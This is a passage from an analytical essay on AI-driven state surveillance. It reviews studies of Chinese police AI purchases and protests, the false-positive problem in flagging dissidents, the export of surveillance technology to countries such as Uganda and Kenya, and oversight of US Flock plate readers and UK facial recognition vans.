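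"Unrest" is also a broad term in this study. On average, only about a quarter of the episodes were street protests or similar actions, and nearly half were threats, such as threats of a boycott. If police with better software also kept more stories out of the news, unrest would seem to fall even if only the reporting had changed. Beraja and colleagues reply that Chinese censors have generally not targeted news of local unrest, and that their results were similar for more and less sensitive kinds. This is reasonable for the years they studied but may not apply to social media or to later years.

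I would not put much weight on the exact figure of a quarter.

The direction of the effect is more credible, because several checks support it. Beraja and colleagues are cautious about its size, and write that they do not credit China's political stability mainly to AI. Their contract data end in 2019, before police could buy today's language models, and their unrest data end in 2020, before the largest protests in a generation. They also did not study any democracies, so their results do not show whether an elected government would have gained less from the same purchases.

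### What the companies gained

The title *AI-tocracy* refers to a loop in which AI strengthens the regime and the regime's purchases improve the AI. To test the second effect, Beraja and colleagues counted the software products that companies registered before and after their first security contract from a prefecture with recent unrest. Within two years, these companies had produced about ten more products than they otherwise would have, a rise of 48.6 percent. About half of the additional products were for commercial customers. One likely reason for the increase is that the contracts gave companies large amounts of police data, which they could reuse to train other products. The companies also became more likely to export.

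Companies that win police contracts might be better connected, so Beraja and colleagues also compared them with companies whose first contract came from another public body in a place with as much unrest. The police contractors still produced about ten more products in the simplest comparison. In one version that controlled for company size and contract value, the gap shrank to four and was no longer statistically significant. Beraja and colleagues consider that version too strict because the money is one of the ways a contract helps a company. They also concede that they are mostly counting small inventions rather than breakthroughs.

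Police buy more AI after unrest, so if the AI prevented unrest very well, they would have less reason to buy more. This loop continues only if some unrest remains, or if officials keep buying out of habit or fear.

### More arrests, less welfare

Fewer protests could mean that police are frightening the public or that they are removing the organisers. Xu (2020), in *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, argues for the second explanation. A ruler can keep people quiet by spending on things that benefit everyone, such as hospitals and pensions, or by locking up the radicals who organise protests. Locking them up is cheaper, but the ruler has to know who they are. Digital surveillance identifies them, so Xu predicts more arrests and less spending on everybody else.

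He tested this on the Golden Shield Project, a police surveillance programme that reached Chinese counties at different times. The first phase linked population databases to identity checks at hotels, internet cafés and ticket offices. If a blacklisted petitioner booked a train to Beijing, the system alerted the local police, who sent officers to stop the journey. Counties where this phase was complete by 2005 later spent 3.6 to 11.6 percent more on public security than the others, depending on the statistical method, and their welfare spending grew more slowly.

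The second phase added street cameras in 660 pilot counties. Xu used a US congressional commission's database of political prisoners to count 4,531 detentions between 2006 and 2017. The average county detained 0.13 people a year, and the camera pilots added about 0.1, nearly doubling a very low rate. The gap between pilot counties and the rest had closed by 2017. Xu suggests that police may have run out of dissidents to arrest, or that dissidents had learned to hide, but he could not test either explanation.

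These results are less certain than they look. To identify the counties that finished the first phase early, Xu used a list of about 40 prefectures whose police won a ministry award for their work on it. Police forces that win awards may be ambitious in other ways. His spending data also stop in 2007, only two years later. In the second phase, cotton and grain output grew more slowly in the pilot counties, which Xu takes as a sign that officials were spending less on farming, but it could equally be a sign that those counties were turning into cities.

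The technology in the study was also mostly databases and ordinary cameras, and face recognition arrived late. So Xu's work is better evidence about digital surveillance in general than about AI. If he is right, though, AI that identifies people more accurately should push governments further in the same direction.

Later research suggests that surveillance also works on people the police never arrest. In a talk listed in Rutgers' *China Calendar* (2022), Xu reported that digital surveillance deters people from taking part in politics. He expects it to spread without much resistance because it intrudes less visibly on their lives. Chen and Zhan, in *Does digital surveillance boost citizen compliance?*, found that it makes Chinese citizens more likely to obey everyday rules, but that the effect fades as they get used to the surveillance and reconsider how risky it is to disobey. A study that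 covers only the first few years after the cameras go up could therefore overstate their effect.

### The calibration dilemma

Xu's theory assumes that surveillance can find the radicals, but Anastasopoulos and Lian doubt that it can do so across a whole population. Any system that rates people needs a threshold above which it flags someone as a risk. A low threshold flags many innocent people, who may become angry, while a high one misses real opponents. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this the autocrat's calibration dilemma and argue that better technology cannot remove it.

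The arithmetic depends on three numbers. Sensitivity (*s*) is the share of real threats that the test flags, the false positive rate (*f*) is the share of harmless people it flags, and *b* is the base rate of real threats. The share of flagged people who are real threats is then

*s* × *b* / (*s* × *b* + *f* × (1 − *b*)).

Suppose a million people include 100 real threats, and a test correctly classifies 99 percent of the threats and 99 percent of everyone else. It flags 99 threats and 9,999 harmless people, so only about 1 percent of those flagged are threats.

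A police force has several ways to improve on this. The table uses invented but plausible numbers.

| Method | Threats flagged | Harmless people flagged | Share of flagged who are threats |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test on everyone | 99 | 9,999 | 1% |
| One test with a stricter threshold, which flags 70% of threats and 0.1% of others | 70 | 1,000 | 7% |
| Two independent tests, both of which must flag the person | 98 | 100 | 50% |
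| Two tests, where the second repeats 30% of the first one's false alarms | 98 | 3,000 | 3% |
| One test on 10,000 people who include all 100 threats | 99 | 99 | 50% |

A second test adds a large gain only if its mistakes are independent of the first test's, and that is hard to achieve. Two models trained on the same police files will probably both flag a man who turns his phone off at night, and if the second model repeats even 30 percent of the first one's false alarms, most of the gain disappears. A different kind of evidence, such as an officer's visit, may be more independent than another model, but it requires the labour that AI was supposed to save.

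Narrowing the search works just as well as a second test, and police do it routinely. They can start with people who attended an earlier protest, or with the friends of a known activist. Moscow's metro system goes further and looks only for faces already on a list. The dilemma is therefore most serious for a government looking for opponents it knows nothing about, as Anastasopoulos and Lian accept.

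They also argue that false positives teach citizens that obedience is no guarantee of safety. The example gives a reason to doubt this, because an obedient citizen has a 1 percent chance of ending up on the list and an opponent has a 99 percent chance. The list barely helps an officer work out which of the 10,098 people on it are dangerous, but it still gives everyone a strong reason to stay out of politics. Obedience would stop being worthwhile only if the police flagged harmless people almost as often as opponents.

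A ruler may not mind false positives, as the mass detentions in Xinjiang suggest. How much these mistakes threaten a ruler depends on who suffers them and what those people can do about it. The Uyghurs are a small minority in China, and most of the country saw little of what happened to them. Treating the residents of Shanghai the same way would create far more dangerous enemies.

The arithmetic also leaves out how people adapt to surveillance. Anastasopoulos and Lian point out that people invent new slang, leave their phones at home or move to private chats, so last month's training data become a poor guide to current behavior. The police can retrain the model, but people then adapt again. This seems right, but it doesn't tell us which side wins. Every precaution also makes it harder for opponents to find new supporters, which helps the government even when it cannot read their messages.

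### What rulers can learn from frightened people

Xu and his critics disagree partly about whether rulers can learn what people really think through surveillance. People who fear punishment hide their opinions, which the economist Timur Kuran calls preference falsification. So the more frightening a ruler is, the less he knows about who opposes him. Elected leaders face this problem much less, because newspapers and voters criticise them openly.

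Xu calls this the vertical information problem. Citizens have a horizontal information problem, because unhappy people will not risk protesting if they cannot see how many others feel the same. Digital surveillance can help with the vertical problem by recording what people do when they are not performing for an official, such as which websites they read and which trains they book.

Anastasopoulos and Lian think surveillance mostly hides the problem. The data come from people who already censor themselves, and they pass through officials who have reasons to change them. A local official may suppress alerts if Beijing demands stability, or inflate the threat if it demands vigilance. The ruler ends up trusting precise numbers more than he should. In a democracy, he would have learned from noisy arguments where things were going wrong.

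Both accounts can be right, because governments use surveillance both to deter people and to learn what they really think, and these aims conflict. People must know they are being watched to be deterred, but a government can learn their real views only if they don't know. Xu suggests a compromise in which rulers publicise a few arrests and otherwise keep surveillance hidden, but admits that visible repression could make people hide their views even more, which would worsen the information problem in the long run.

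Governments that exaggerate what their AI can do are trying to deter dissent. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this the panopticon bluff, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which inmates never know whether a guard is watching. The bluff takes few resources, but it can stop working if people see the system fail, and the government may then discover much more discontent than its data showed.

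### Health codes and the 2022 protests

China's zero-Covid policy, with its health codes, came close to a nationwide test of these ideas. The codes wrongly classified some people as infection risks, and those people had little chance to find out why or to appeal. Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that public anger grew as these mistakes accumulated, and that the red codes in Henan showed everyone that officials could use the system for political purposes.

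In October 2022, someone hung banners from Sitong Bridge in Beijing attacking the "dictator". In late November, after a fire killed people in an apartment block in Urumqi, the locked-down capital of Xinjiang, crowds gathered in several cities and held up blank sheets of paper. The sheets contained no forbidden words, which made it harder for the authorities to justify a crackdown. People in Urumqi were among the first to protest, even though Xinjiang had the most intensive surveillance in China.

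On 7 December the government announced its biggest relaxation of the Covid rules yet. It also detained or put pressure on some of the protesters and suppressed discussion of what had happened. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this pattern "threshold whiplash", in which the authorities tighten control until people push back and then suddenly loosen it.

This episode is only partly about AI. The health codes flagged infection risks, not dissidents, and much of the anger was about the lockdowns themselves, which would have been hard to bear even with perfect codes. Economic strain also pushed the government to change course. But the episode does support a narrower point about identification. A system that can name every person in a crowd is a serious threat to ten protesters but less of a threat to ten thousand, because the police cannot arrest them all at once and each protester can see the others.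 The lockdowns had given people across the country the same grievance at the same time, which did much to solve their horizontal problem.

The government stayed in power and later punished some of the participants. Surveillance may therefore have been more useful for preventing a second wave than for stopping the first.

Protests have continued since then. Freedom House's *China Dissent Monitor* (2026), which draws on news reports, civil society groups and social media, recorded 5,343 cases of dissent in 2025, up 44 percent from 3,704 in 2024. In the last quarter of 2025, workers led 54 percent of the protests and property owners 22 percent. Carrozza and colleagues cite this increase as a reason to doubt that digital control works as well as people assume.

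The numbers are hard to interpret, however. The project finds most of its cases by searching Chinese social media, and its research lead, Kevin Slaten, says in a report relayed by Tibetan Review that the real number of protests is much higher. Censorship is one reason the count is too low. When Freedom House checked 2,970 posts about protests on the video app Douyin, two-thirds had disappeared. A change in the count could therefore reflect a change in how many posts the researchers found before censors removed them.

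Even if protests really are increasing, they might have increased more without AI. China's economy has slowed, and Freedom House links a 60 percent rise in wage protests before the 2026 Lunar New Year to companies that could not pay their workers. Carrozza and colleagues themselves say that surveillance may be suppressing dissent that would otherwise occur. *AI-tocracy* tried to estimate this suppressed unrest with its weather method, and a rising total of protests does not contradict that estimate.

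Workers who demand unpaid wages are also not usually trying to bring down the government. Beraja and colleagues mention a theory that reports of local unrest help Beijing learn what its local officials are hiding. If so, a ruler who lacks such information has a reason to tolerate some protests, and the number of protests would be a poor measure of how secure he is.

### Iran's cameras and the January 2026 uprising

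Iran is the harshest recent test. According to Anastasopoulos and Lian, the government responded to the 2022 "Woman, Life, Freedom" protests by installing AI street cameras to detect women who broke the compulsory dress code. Women kept defying the code in public. In January 2026, they write, millions of people joined protests in all 31 provinces, the largest since the 1979 revolution. The security forces used live ammunition and had help from foreign Shia militias. Anastasopoulos and Lian put the possible death toll at more than 30,000, which outsiders will find very hard to verify.

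They conclude that the regime survived through extreme violence rather than technology. That seems fair, but the cameras are weak evidence about whether AI could have prevented the uprising, because they were used to detect uncovered hair. They are better evidence about enforcement. A camera can identify a woman without a headscarf in a second, but somebody still has to fine or arrest her, and that becomes impractical when large numbers of women refuse to comply.

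The killings bear more directly on the labour argument. If AI frees rulers from depending on people who might refuse orders, a government with modern surveillance should need fewer men willing to shoot into a crowd. According to this account, Iran's rulers needed a great many and also brought in foreigners.

Iran and the Chinese protests of 2022 are weak evidence that AI surveillance fails. Both are famous because people took to the streets. If the police arrest an organiser early, or if she decides that the risk is too great, there is no uprising to write about. Any list of uprisings that happened despite surveillance therefore leaves out the cases where surveillance prevented one.

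## Do exports of surveillance technology spread authoritarian practices?

Exports could extend the danger of AI surveillance beyond the citizens of the countries that develop it, so how China develops AI could matter to people who have never lived under the Chinese Communist Party. A Chinese company that sells cameras and face recognition to a foreign city may also be giving its rulers a cheaper way to find protesters, and a government that used to tolerate opposition might stop tolerating it.

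Sales figures alone can't show that exports of surveillance technology spread authoritarian practices, because many buyers may already have been spying on and jailing their critics. To fully support the claim, we would need evidence that the equipment changes how buyers behave, and that Chinese equipment does so more than American or German equipment.

### Counting the buyers

Steven Feldstein's AI Global Surveillance Index, published by the Carnegie Endowment (2019), was one of the first worldwide counts of countries using AI surveillance. He searched public sources on 176 countries and found at least 75 that used it. According to *Watching the Watchers*, a summary of the index, Huawei sold to governments in 50 countries, while IBM, the largest American supplier, sold to 11. *Confucius, Cyberpunk and Mr. Science* (2021) quotes the index's finding that 51 percent of advanced democracies used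 the technology, compared with 37 percent of closed autocracies and 41 percent of the countries in between.

The newest comparable worldwide count appears to be Feldstein's update, *Global Struggle Over AI Surveillance* (2022). It found AI surveillance tools in 97 countries, 52 of which V-Dem classed as democracies. V-Dem counted about 90 democracies and 90 autocracies at the time, so roughly 58 percent of democracies and half of autocracies had the tools. Some of the rise from 75 countries to 97 may reflect three more years of press reports to search.

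The index records only whether a country has the technology, so a democracy where one police force is testing face recognition counts the same as China. IPVM, a trade publication on video surveillance, complained in *Critiquing Carnegie's AI Surveillance Paper* that the 2019 edition misjudged how far China's use exceeds that of Western democracies, and that its list of key suppliers contained basic errors. Feldstein made some corrections in response. He did not try to separate legitimate uses from abuses, so the index cannot show that democracies and autocracies use these tools in the same way.

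### Who buys from China

*Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) studied the sales themselves. The same economists had found in *AI-tocracy* that Chinese companies became more likely to export after winning police contracts. For the 2025 paper, they started with the 1,300 sources behind Feldstein's 2019 index, only 313 of which described an actual AI trade deal. They then searched for deals by every surveillance AI company in a large financial database. In total they found 1,636 deals between 2008 and 2021, with sellers in 36 countries and buyers in 136. China had the most, with 250, followed by the United States with 215.

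Most of their analysis covers the 100 largest economies, which they divided by Polity score, a common measure of how democratic a country is. They compared mature democracies with the rest, a group that combines autocracies and weak democracies.

| Average deals per buying country, 2008–2021 | Mature democracies | Autocracies and weak democracies |
|---|---|---|
| From all exporters | 18.2 | 8.5 |
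| From China | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| From the United States | 2.4 | 0.8 |

Mature democracies bought more than twice as much surveillance AI as autocracies and weak democracies did. When Beraja and colleagues write that autocracies and weak democracies are "more likely" to import it, they are comparing it with other advanced technologies, such as robots. After adjusting for wealth and distance, these countries were about 4 percentage points less likely than mature democracies to import other advanced technologies from a given exporter, but about equally likely to import surveillance AI.

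China's own sales do lean towards less democratic buyers. With the same adjustments, China was about 22 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI to an autocracy or weak democracy than to a mature democracy, though the data are compatible with anything from 2 to 42 points. The United States was about equally likely to sell to either group. Self-imposed bans by American companies don't seem to explain the difference. Only three of the 23 American companies in the data (IBM, Microsoft and Google) had announced one, and before the first ban in 2018 American sales leaned towards mature democracies.

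Beraja and colleagues found that when unrest in an autocracy or weak democracy was one standard deviation higher, the country was 7 to 10 percentage points more likely to buy Chinese surveillance AI that year. They found no such pattern in mature democracies, in sales of American surveillance AI, or in China's other advanced exports. Imports had not been rising before the unrest, so they think the unrest caused the purchases. That is plausible, but the result is only just statistically significant by the usual standard, and in the simplest version of the analysis it is not. Because the data are yearly, it is also impossible to tell whether a deal came before or after unrest in the same year.

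All of this evidence depends on publicly reported deals. American companies may not disclose sales to dictators, although Beraja and colleagues got similar results when they excluded the United States from the comparison. They know the price of only about one deal in twenty, so they usually count a small trial the same as a national camera network.

### What happens to the buyers' institutions

Whether exports spread authoritarian practices depends most on what happens after the sale. Beraja and colleagues compared the quality of elections in each country around 2006 and around 2019, using an index that covers matters such as harassment of the opposition and media bias. They tested whether election quality fell further in countries that bought more Chinese surveillance AI during years of high unrest. Among 46 autocracies and weak democracies, purchases one standard deviation higher in those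 years were associated with a fall of 0.5 to 0.7 points on the index, about one standard deviation for countries of this type. They found no consistent decline among mature democracies.

Beraja and colleagues acknowledge that this is a correlation. They suggest that a government trying to increase its control may buy cameras and rig elections as part of the same effort. Autocracies and weak democracies also imported more Chinese weapons in years of unrest, which is consistent with that explanation.

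The same test on American surveillance AI found that purchases from the United States were also associated with a fall of 0.5 to 0.7 points, which weakens the case that the seller's politics matter most. The American estimate is noisier and could be due to chance, but these figures give no evidence that American equipment is safer in the hands of the same buyers. China plays a larger role because it sells them more of this technology.

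Beraja and colleagues also looked at which of these countries became consolidated democracies. Only one of the 21 that had bought more Chinese AI than the median during unrest did, compared with five of the other 23. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large nearly one time in five. Countries already moving towards democracy may also have been less interested in buying the technology.

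### Uganda: cameras and the opposition

Uganda is one of the better-documented buyers. Its president, Yoweri Museveni, has ruled since 1986. Reuters reported in 2019 that the country's cash-strapped police had spent $126 million on a Huawei camera network. iAfrica's *AI Surveillance Spending Tops $2 Billion Across 11 African Nations* puts the network at about 5,000 cameras.

In November 2020 the authorities arrested Bobi Wine, a singer who was running for president against Museveni, and more than 50 people died in the protests that followed. The police said they were using the cameras, including face recognition and number-plate readers, to track down suspects. They reported more than 800 arrests, a figure that includes arrests that didn't come from a camera match.

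A year earlier, the Wall Street Journal had reported that Huawei technicians helped Ugandan officers get into Wine's WhatsApp messages, after which the authorities broke up his planned rallies. Huawei denied it. The newspaper found no evidence that Beijing or Huawei's senior executives had ordered the work, or that any special feature of Huawei's equipment had made it possible. This episode is better known, but it provides little evidence about AI because breaking into someone's messages is ordinary hacking.

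The 2020 arrests are good evidence that an authoritarian government used imported face recognition against protesters, but much weaker evidence that importing it changed Ugandan politics. Museveni's police had been beating and jailing his opponents for years before the cameras arrived, and the security forces put down the protests mainly with guns.

### Kenya: the promised fall in crime

Kenya adopted a Huawei surveillance system after gunmen from the Somali group Al-Shabaab killed dozens of people at the Westgate shopping mall in Nairobi in 2013. According to Jili (2026) in *Why US Warnings About Chinese Technology Fall Short*, the system was meant to provide face recognition, command centres and a faster police response, and the Export-Import Bank of China lent the money on easy terms. The system also gave the government something visible to show a frightened public.

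Huawei later claimed that crime had fallen by 46 percent between 2014 and 2015 in the areas the system covered. In 2019, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank in Washington, compared this claim with Kenyan police statistics, which showed a much smaller fall in Nairobi and a rise in Mombasa. By 2017, reported crime in Nairobi was higher than before the installation. The official figures don't show the improvement Huawei advertised, but they also don't prove that the cameras did nothing, since crime might have risen even more without them.

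In March 2026 the Institute of Development Studies, a British research centre, published a study of 11 African countries that had spent at least $2 billion on Chinese-built surveillance systems. Its researchers found "no compelling evidence" that surveillance reduces crime or terrorism overall, according to Biometric Update's *Smart City projects in 11 African countries reveal major digital authoritarianism risks*. But they found that governments were using the systems to monitor opponents, journalists and peaceful protesters.

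Evidence about the political effects can also be limited. Yosr Jouini, who wrote the section on Algeria, told iAfrica that police had arrested many protesters there but "we don't know for sure if it was based on the cameras." She thinks the possibility that it was is enough to discourage people from protesting.

Jili identifies another harm in Kenya, which arose from how the government bought its surveillance system. The government rushed the loan arrangements, which made the selection less competitive and transparent. On Glasius's definition, officials who deliberately keep the public from learning how they bought a police system are engaging in an authoritarian practice, even if the system never identifies anyone. Exports can spread authoritarian practices in this way, but this has little to do with AI, since a government could buy a railway the same way.

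### Supply and demand

American officials often say that China pushes surveillance technology on the world. Greitens (2020), in *Dealing with Demand for China's Global Surveillance Exports*, tested this claim with her own dataset. She counted only platforms, her term for systems that combine cameras, police records and other data in a command centre, and found Chinese platforms in at least 80 countries between 2008 and 2019.

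Countries with high crime rates and countries of strategic importance to China were both more likely to have a Chinese surveillance system, which suggests that local demand and Chinese supply each play a part. The level of democracy made little difference, and the list of adopters includes France and Germany as well as Laos and Saudi Arabia. This can be reconciled with the later export study, in which China's deals are split almost evenly between mature democracies and other countries. The lean towards autocracies becomes clear only after adjusting for the fact that autocracies are usually poorer.

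According to Olvera, more than 70 percent of Huawei's "safe city" agreements between 2009 and 2018 were with countries that Freedom House rated partly free or not free on average. About 55 percent of all countries had one of those ratings in 2018, so this figure also calls for caution as evidence of a strong preference for repressive customers.

In the Philippines, Chinese supply met a local demand for better policing. During Xi Jinping's visit in November 2018, the Philippine government agreed to have Huawei and a Chinese construction company build a system of 12,000 cameras. It wanted to cut crime by 15 percent and police response times by 25 percent. China Eximbank was to lend 94 percent of the project's cost of 20.31 billion pesos (close to $400 million). Filipino legislators then objected on grounds of privacy and cybersecurity, and the interior secretary promised that Filipinos would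 handle all the data.

Loans that must be spent on Chinese surveillance equipment are common. Semafor's *Africa's rising spending on Chinese surveillance tech* (2026) gives the example of a $250 million Eximbank loan for Hikvision cameras and a command centre from Huawei or ZTE. Yet Beraja and colleagues found no sign that countries receiving more Chinese aid buy more surveillance AI, and Chinese infrastructure investment, unlike AI purchases, does not rise with unrest. Cheap credit may determine which supplier wins a contract without creating the demand for cameras.

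China also exports expertise. Greitens co-authored a 2026 Carnegie Endowment paper on China's police diplomacy. According to a summary of the paper from the Strauss Center at the University of Texas, China has signed at least 205 police and security cooperation agreements with more than 74 countries since 2006. In October 2026 the Strauss Center announced another report, by a research team called Tearline, on Chinese construction of police training facilities in at least four countries, including Nepal and Costa Rica. *Exporting the Great Firewall*, in Georgetown Security Studies Review, describes a large leak in September 2025 that revealed how Chinese internet censorship tools reach foreign governments. Providing training and censorship systems is closer to exporting a practice than selling cameras is, because the seller is teaching the buyer how to control people.

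The Atlantic Council's *China's Surveillance Ecosystem* (2022) attributes the trade to the interaction of Chinese strategy and local politics, which seems right. Demand probably explains most of the timing of governments' purchases, and supply explains much of why they buy from China. The important policy question is what buyers would do if China stopped selling. Some would go without, especially those that need Chinese loans, but others would find another supplier.

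### Sellers in democracies

Companies in democracies also export surveillance technology. In the export study, Germany has 124 deals for "smart city" systems, second to China's 158. One German sale was to China, where Bosch supplied security equipment for the bridge linking Hong Kong, Zhuhai and Macau. Amnesty International reported in 2020 that the French company Morpho, now part of Idemia, had sold face recognition to Shanghai's police, and that Noldus, a Dutch company, had sold emotion-recognition software to Chinese public security bodies.

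American companies have also supplied components. *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 4)* (2021) summarises a New York Times investigation into Intel and Nvidia, which sold chips to the Chinese company Sugon. Sugon's marketing described the chips' use in surveillance. Both American companies had promoted Sugon as a success story, and later said they had not known that it might violate Uyghurs' rights.

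Israel's best-known surveillance export is Pegasus, spyware made by NSO Group that takes over a target's phone and copies what is on it. NSO has sold it to governments including Saudi Arabia's. Pegasus is not AI surveillance, but Jili cites it as one reason many governments regard American warnings about China as hypocritical.

Democracies restrict some of these sales. The EU's Dual-Use Regulation applies to goods and software with both civil and military uses, and *Ordre public exceptions for algorithmic surveillance patents* (2024) argues that surveillance algorithms can qualify. Under the 2021 version, companies need a licence even for unlisted cyber-surveillance products if their government warns them that the buyer may use the products for internal repression. But the rule covers only products specially designed for covert surveillance, which may not include visible street cameras.

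American rules on surveillance equipment, which are separate from the limits on AI chips, have mostly targeted particular companies. The United States blacklisted Hikvision and Dahua in 2019 over their role in Xinjiang, and NSO in 2021. Blacklisting limits what Americans can sell to these companies but does not stop the companies from selling to countries such as Uganda. In July 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring licences to export certain face-recognition systems. Israel's defence ministry licenses spyware sales, and in late 2021 it reportedly cut its list of approved countries for cyber exports from 102 to 37, with Saudi Arabia among those removed.

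Controls of this kind can keep companies in democracies out of the worst deals, but they have less effect on a ruler who can buy from China. Beraja told Olvera that export controls and sanctions have to seriously hurt repressive leaders, and that symbolic ones fail against governments that trade little with the countries imposing them.

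## Do liberal democracies restrain AI surveillance in practice?

Mature democracies buy more surveillance AI than autocracies do, so the comparison can't depend on democracies going without it. It depends on what happens after they install it. A democracy can use the same cameras as China with less danger to its citizens, provided that people outside the police and the ministries can do four things:

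1. Discover the system: find out that it exists, what it does and whom it affects.
2. Challenge it: take a wrongful match or an unlawful search to someone independent who can put it right.
3. Limit it: set rules for its use that somebody enforces.
4. Remove it: shut it down and delete the data.

A law on paper is not enough to pass any of these tests. The tests also build on each other, since people cannot sue over a camera network if they don't know it exists. China and Russia do badly on all four. Outsiders learned how Xinjiang's policing platform works from a copy of its app that Human Rights Watch obtained. Russians who appealed against protest convictions based on surveillance lost about nine times in ten.

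### Six systems in six countries

In June 2026 Sania and colleagues published one of the few direct comparisons across regime types. They followed six systems through ten stages, from the original idea through procurement and testing to oversight and current use. At each stage they looked for features that enable practices they consider authoritarian, such as weakening accountability or coercing people before they have done anything. They used public material, including audits, press investigations and leaked screenshots, most of it gathered in July and August 2025.

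| System | Country | V-Dem type, end of 2025 | What it does | Status in the study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flock licence-plate readers | United States | Electoral democracy | Record passing vehicles for police and private customers | Expanding |
| Live facial recognition vans | United Kingdom | Electoral democracy | Compare faces in the street with police watch lists | Expanding |
| SlimmeCheck | Netherlands | Liberal democracy | Rated welfare applications for likely fraud | Dismantled |
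| Lavender | Israel, used in Gaza | Electoral democracy | Picked out suspected militants as targets | Reportedly out of use |
| Integrated Joint Operations Platform | China | Closed autocracy | Flags residents of Xinjiang to police | Expanding |
| Sfera | Russia | Electoral autocracy | Recognises faces in the Moscow metro | Expanding |

Sania and colleagues expected the harmful features to differ a lot between regime types, but found them in all six systems. Russia's 2022 law on biometric data exempts the police and intelligence services. American officers have to give a reason when they search Flock's database, but many enter reasons too vague for an auditor to use. Officials had formally dismantled only one of the six systems, SlimmeCheck.

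This doesn't show that the risk is equal everywhere. Sania and colleagues chose systems that were already controversial and well documented in English, so they were almost certain to find troubling features in each. A city that considered face recognition and rejected it could not appear in their sample. They also compared which features the systems had, not the scale or effects of those features, so a vague search log in Ohio and a platform used to send more than 15,000 people to camps in a week can both count as weak accountability.

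Sania and colleagues looked for features that enable abuse and left those that might counteract it for later work. This is the biggest gap in their study, since defenders of the comparison mostly make claims about the features that might counteract abuse. Sania and colleagues acknowledge these limits and warn against generalising from six cases.

Their results hint at a difference between regimes. Bernard (2026), in *Researchers Detail How AI Systems Can Enable Authoritarianism*, reports that control of information and pre-emptive repression appeared in the Chinese and Russian systems, while safeguards that exist mainly for show were more of a problem in the American and Israeli ones. Even if nobody enforces a safeguard, a court or a newspaper can still hold officials to it, and most people in Xinjiang have no such protection.

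The researchers found more technical detail about the Xinjiang platform than about Flock, and suggest that such gaps reflect differences in oversight. This seems to favour the autocracies. But the detail about Xinjiang comes largely from leaks and reverse engineering, without the Chinese government's help, so it is better evidence of investigators' persistence than of accountability in China.

Lavender is a harder case for defenders of democracies, because a democracy built it and it had the deadliest consequences of the six. Sania and colleagues cite reports that it misidentified about 10 percent of the people it marked as militants, and that analysts spent 20 seconds on each one, checking little more than whether the target was male. The Israeli army says that analysts verify every target against international law. People in Gaza cannot vote in Israeli elections, so the four tests have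 to be applied from the point of view of the people being watched, even when they are not citizens of the country watching them.

### Flock's licence-plate cameras

Flock Safety, an American company founded in 2017, has roughly 120,000 cameras across the United States. Each one photographs passing vehicles and turns the image into searchable data, including the plate, time, place and details such as a bumper sticker or missing hubcap. For CBS News' *Texas lawmakers propose banning or restricting Flock cameras*, reporters gave Dallas police the license plate number of one of the station's vehicles. Flock cameras had photographed it 87 times in a month.

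Police departments own the data from their cameras and can share it through a national network, so an officer in one state can look up a driver in another. This makes the network far more powerful than any one town's cameras. Homeowners' associations and shops are customers too.

Americans have discovered a lot about how police use Flock cameras. Mark Williams, a lawyer in Wilmington, North Carolina, obtained logs of nearly 3.9 million searches of the state's data between March and May 2026. According to The New Republic's *They Voted to Get Rid of Flock Cameras*, about 90 percent came from agencies outside the state, and Houston police made more than 306,000. But such discoveries depend on persistent individuals and often come late. When residents of New Hanover County, where Wilmington is, complained about the cameras in August, several county commissioners said they had not known the details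 of the sheriff's contract. Flock offers a public web page that shows how a department uses its cameras, but Action News Jax's *The Flock factor* notes that each department decides whether to turn it on.

Challenging a search or a match is much harder, because drivers don't normally learn that anyone has looked them up. Florida troopers jailed a 23-year-old shop worker, Lindsey Isaacs, for 13 days after Flock's software wrongly linked her car to a crash that killed three people, although the car had no collision damage. The Institute for Justice, a libertarian law firm, has counted at least 200 cases in which officers abused plate readers. One Georgia police chief used Flock about 600 times to follow his ex-girlfriend and her child. CBS News' *Madison Heights to disconnect city-run Flock license plate reader cameras* cites a Washington Post count of 46 officers charged with or accused of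 misusing the system. Prosecutions can punish officers who search for private reasons, but they do little about searches that a police chief approves of.

Legal limits are common but vary widely. Jalopnik's *Flock Cameras And Their Contracts Can (And Do) Have State-Specific Provisions* counts 27 states with laws on plate readers as of September 2026. Virginia requires police to delete routine data after 21 days, while Nebraska lets them keep it for 180. A national network makes such rules easy to evade. In the North Carolina logs, officers labelled more than 341,000 searches as being for traffic infractions, a use the state forbids.

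In August 2026, Flock responded to the criticism by cutting the time it keeps new customers' data from 30 days to seven and requiring a case code for each search. These are improvements, but Flock could loosen its rules again when the pressure stops.

This case differs most from China or Russia in the removal of cameras. Jalopnik's *The Number Of Cities That Have Dropped Flock Camera Contracts* reports that DeFlock, an activist group that maps the cameras, counted 149 cities and counties that cancelled or rejected contracts or switched cameras off in the first eight months of 2026, more than half of them in August. Florida ordered the cameras off its state highways, and the governor of Texas paused state funding for them. In November, 54 percent of voters in League City, Texas, voted against police use of Flock. Infobae's *Los votantes de una ciudad de Texas ordenaron apagar las cámaras*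 (2026) reports that the city began covering its 55 cameras with bags two days later because its contract prevented it from taking them down immediately.

Some of these victories are limited. The city council of Sparks, Nevada, dropped Flock and soon signed a five-year contract for plate readers with another company, Axon. Neighbouring Reno will end its Flock contract in March 2027, but KUNR's *City of Reno will not renew Flock contract* (2026) quotes a council member saying the city may look for a replacement. Jacksonville's sheriff, who wants the cameras back in Florida, has won a $70 million federal technology grant that includes money for plate readers. The 149 places are also a small fraction of the more than 6,000 cities where Flock operates. Voters can remove a supplier fairly quickly, but it is too early to say whether they can stop their cities from using plate readers.

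### Live facial recognition in Britain

British police park vans with cameras in busy streets and compare the faces of passers-by with a watch list. If the software finds a match, an officer checks it before stopping anyone, and the police say the system immediately deletes images of faces that don't match.

The police usually announce these operations and publish some results, so finding out about them is easier than with Flock. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition rollout widens as police oversight rules take shape* reports that Hampshire's force scanned 406,001 faces in 20 deployments over a year and made 26 arrests, or one for about every 15,600 faces. Suffolk's police scanned 82,590 faces in August 2026 and made four arrests, two of them during a deployment in which the software raised no alerts. London's Metropolitan Police reported 962 arrests in the year to September 2025 and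 now claims more than 3,000 in two years. But the government admits that it keeps no central record of arrests or convictions resulting from the technology, so nobody can reliably measure what the scanning achieves nationally.

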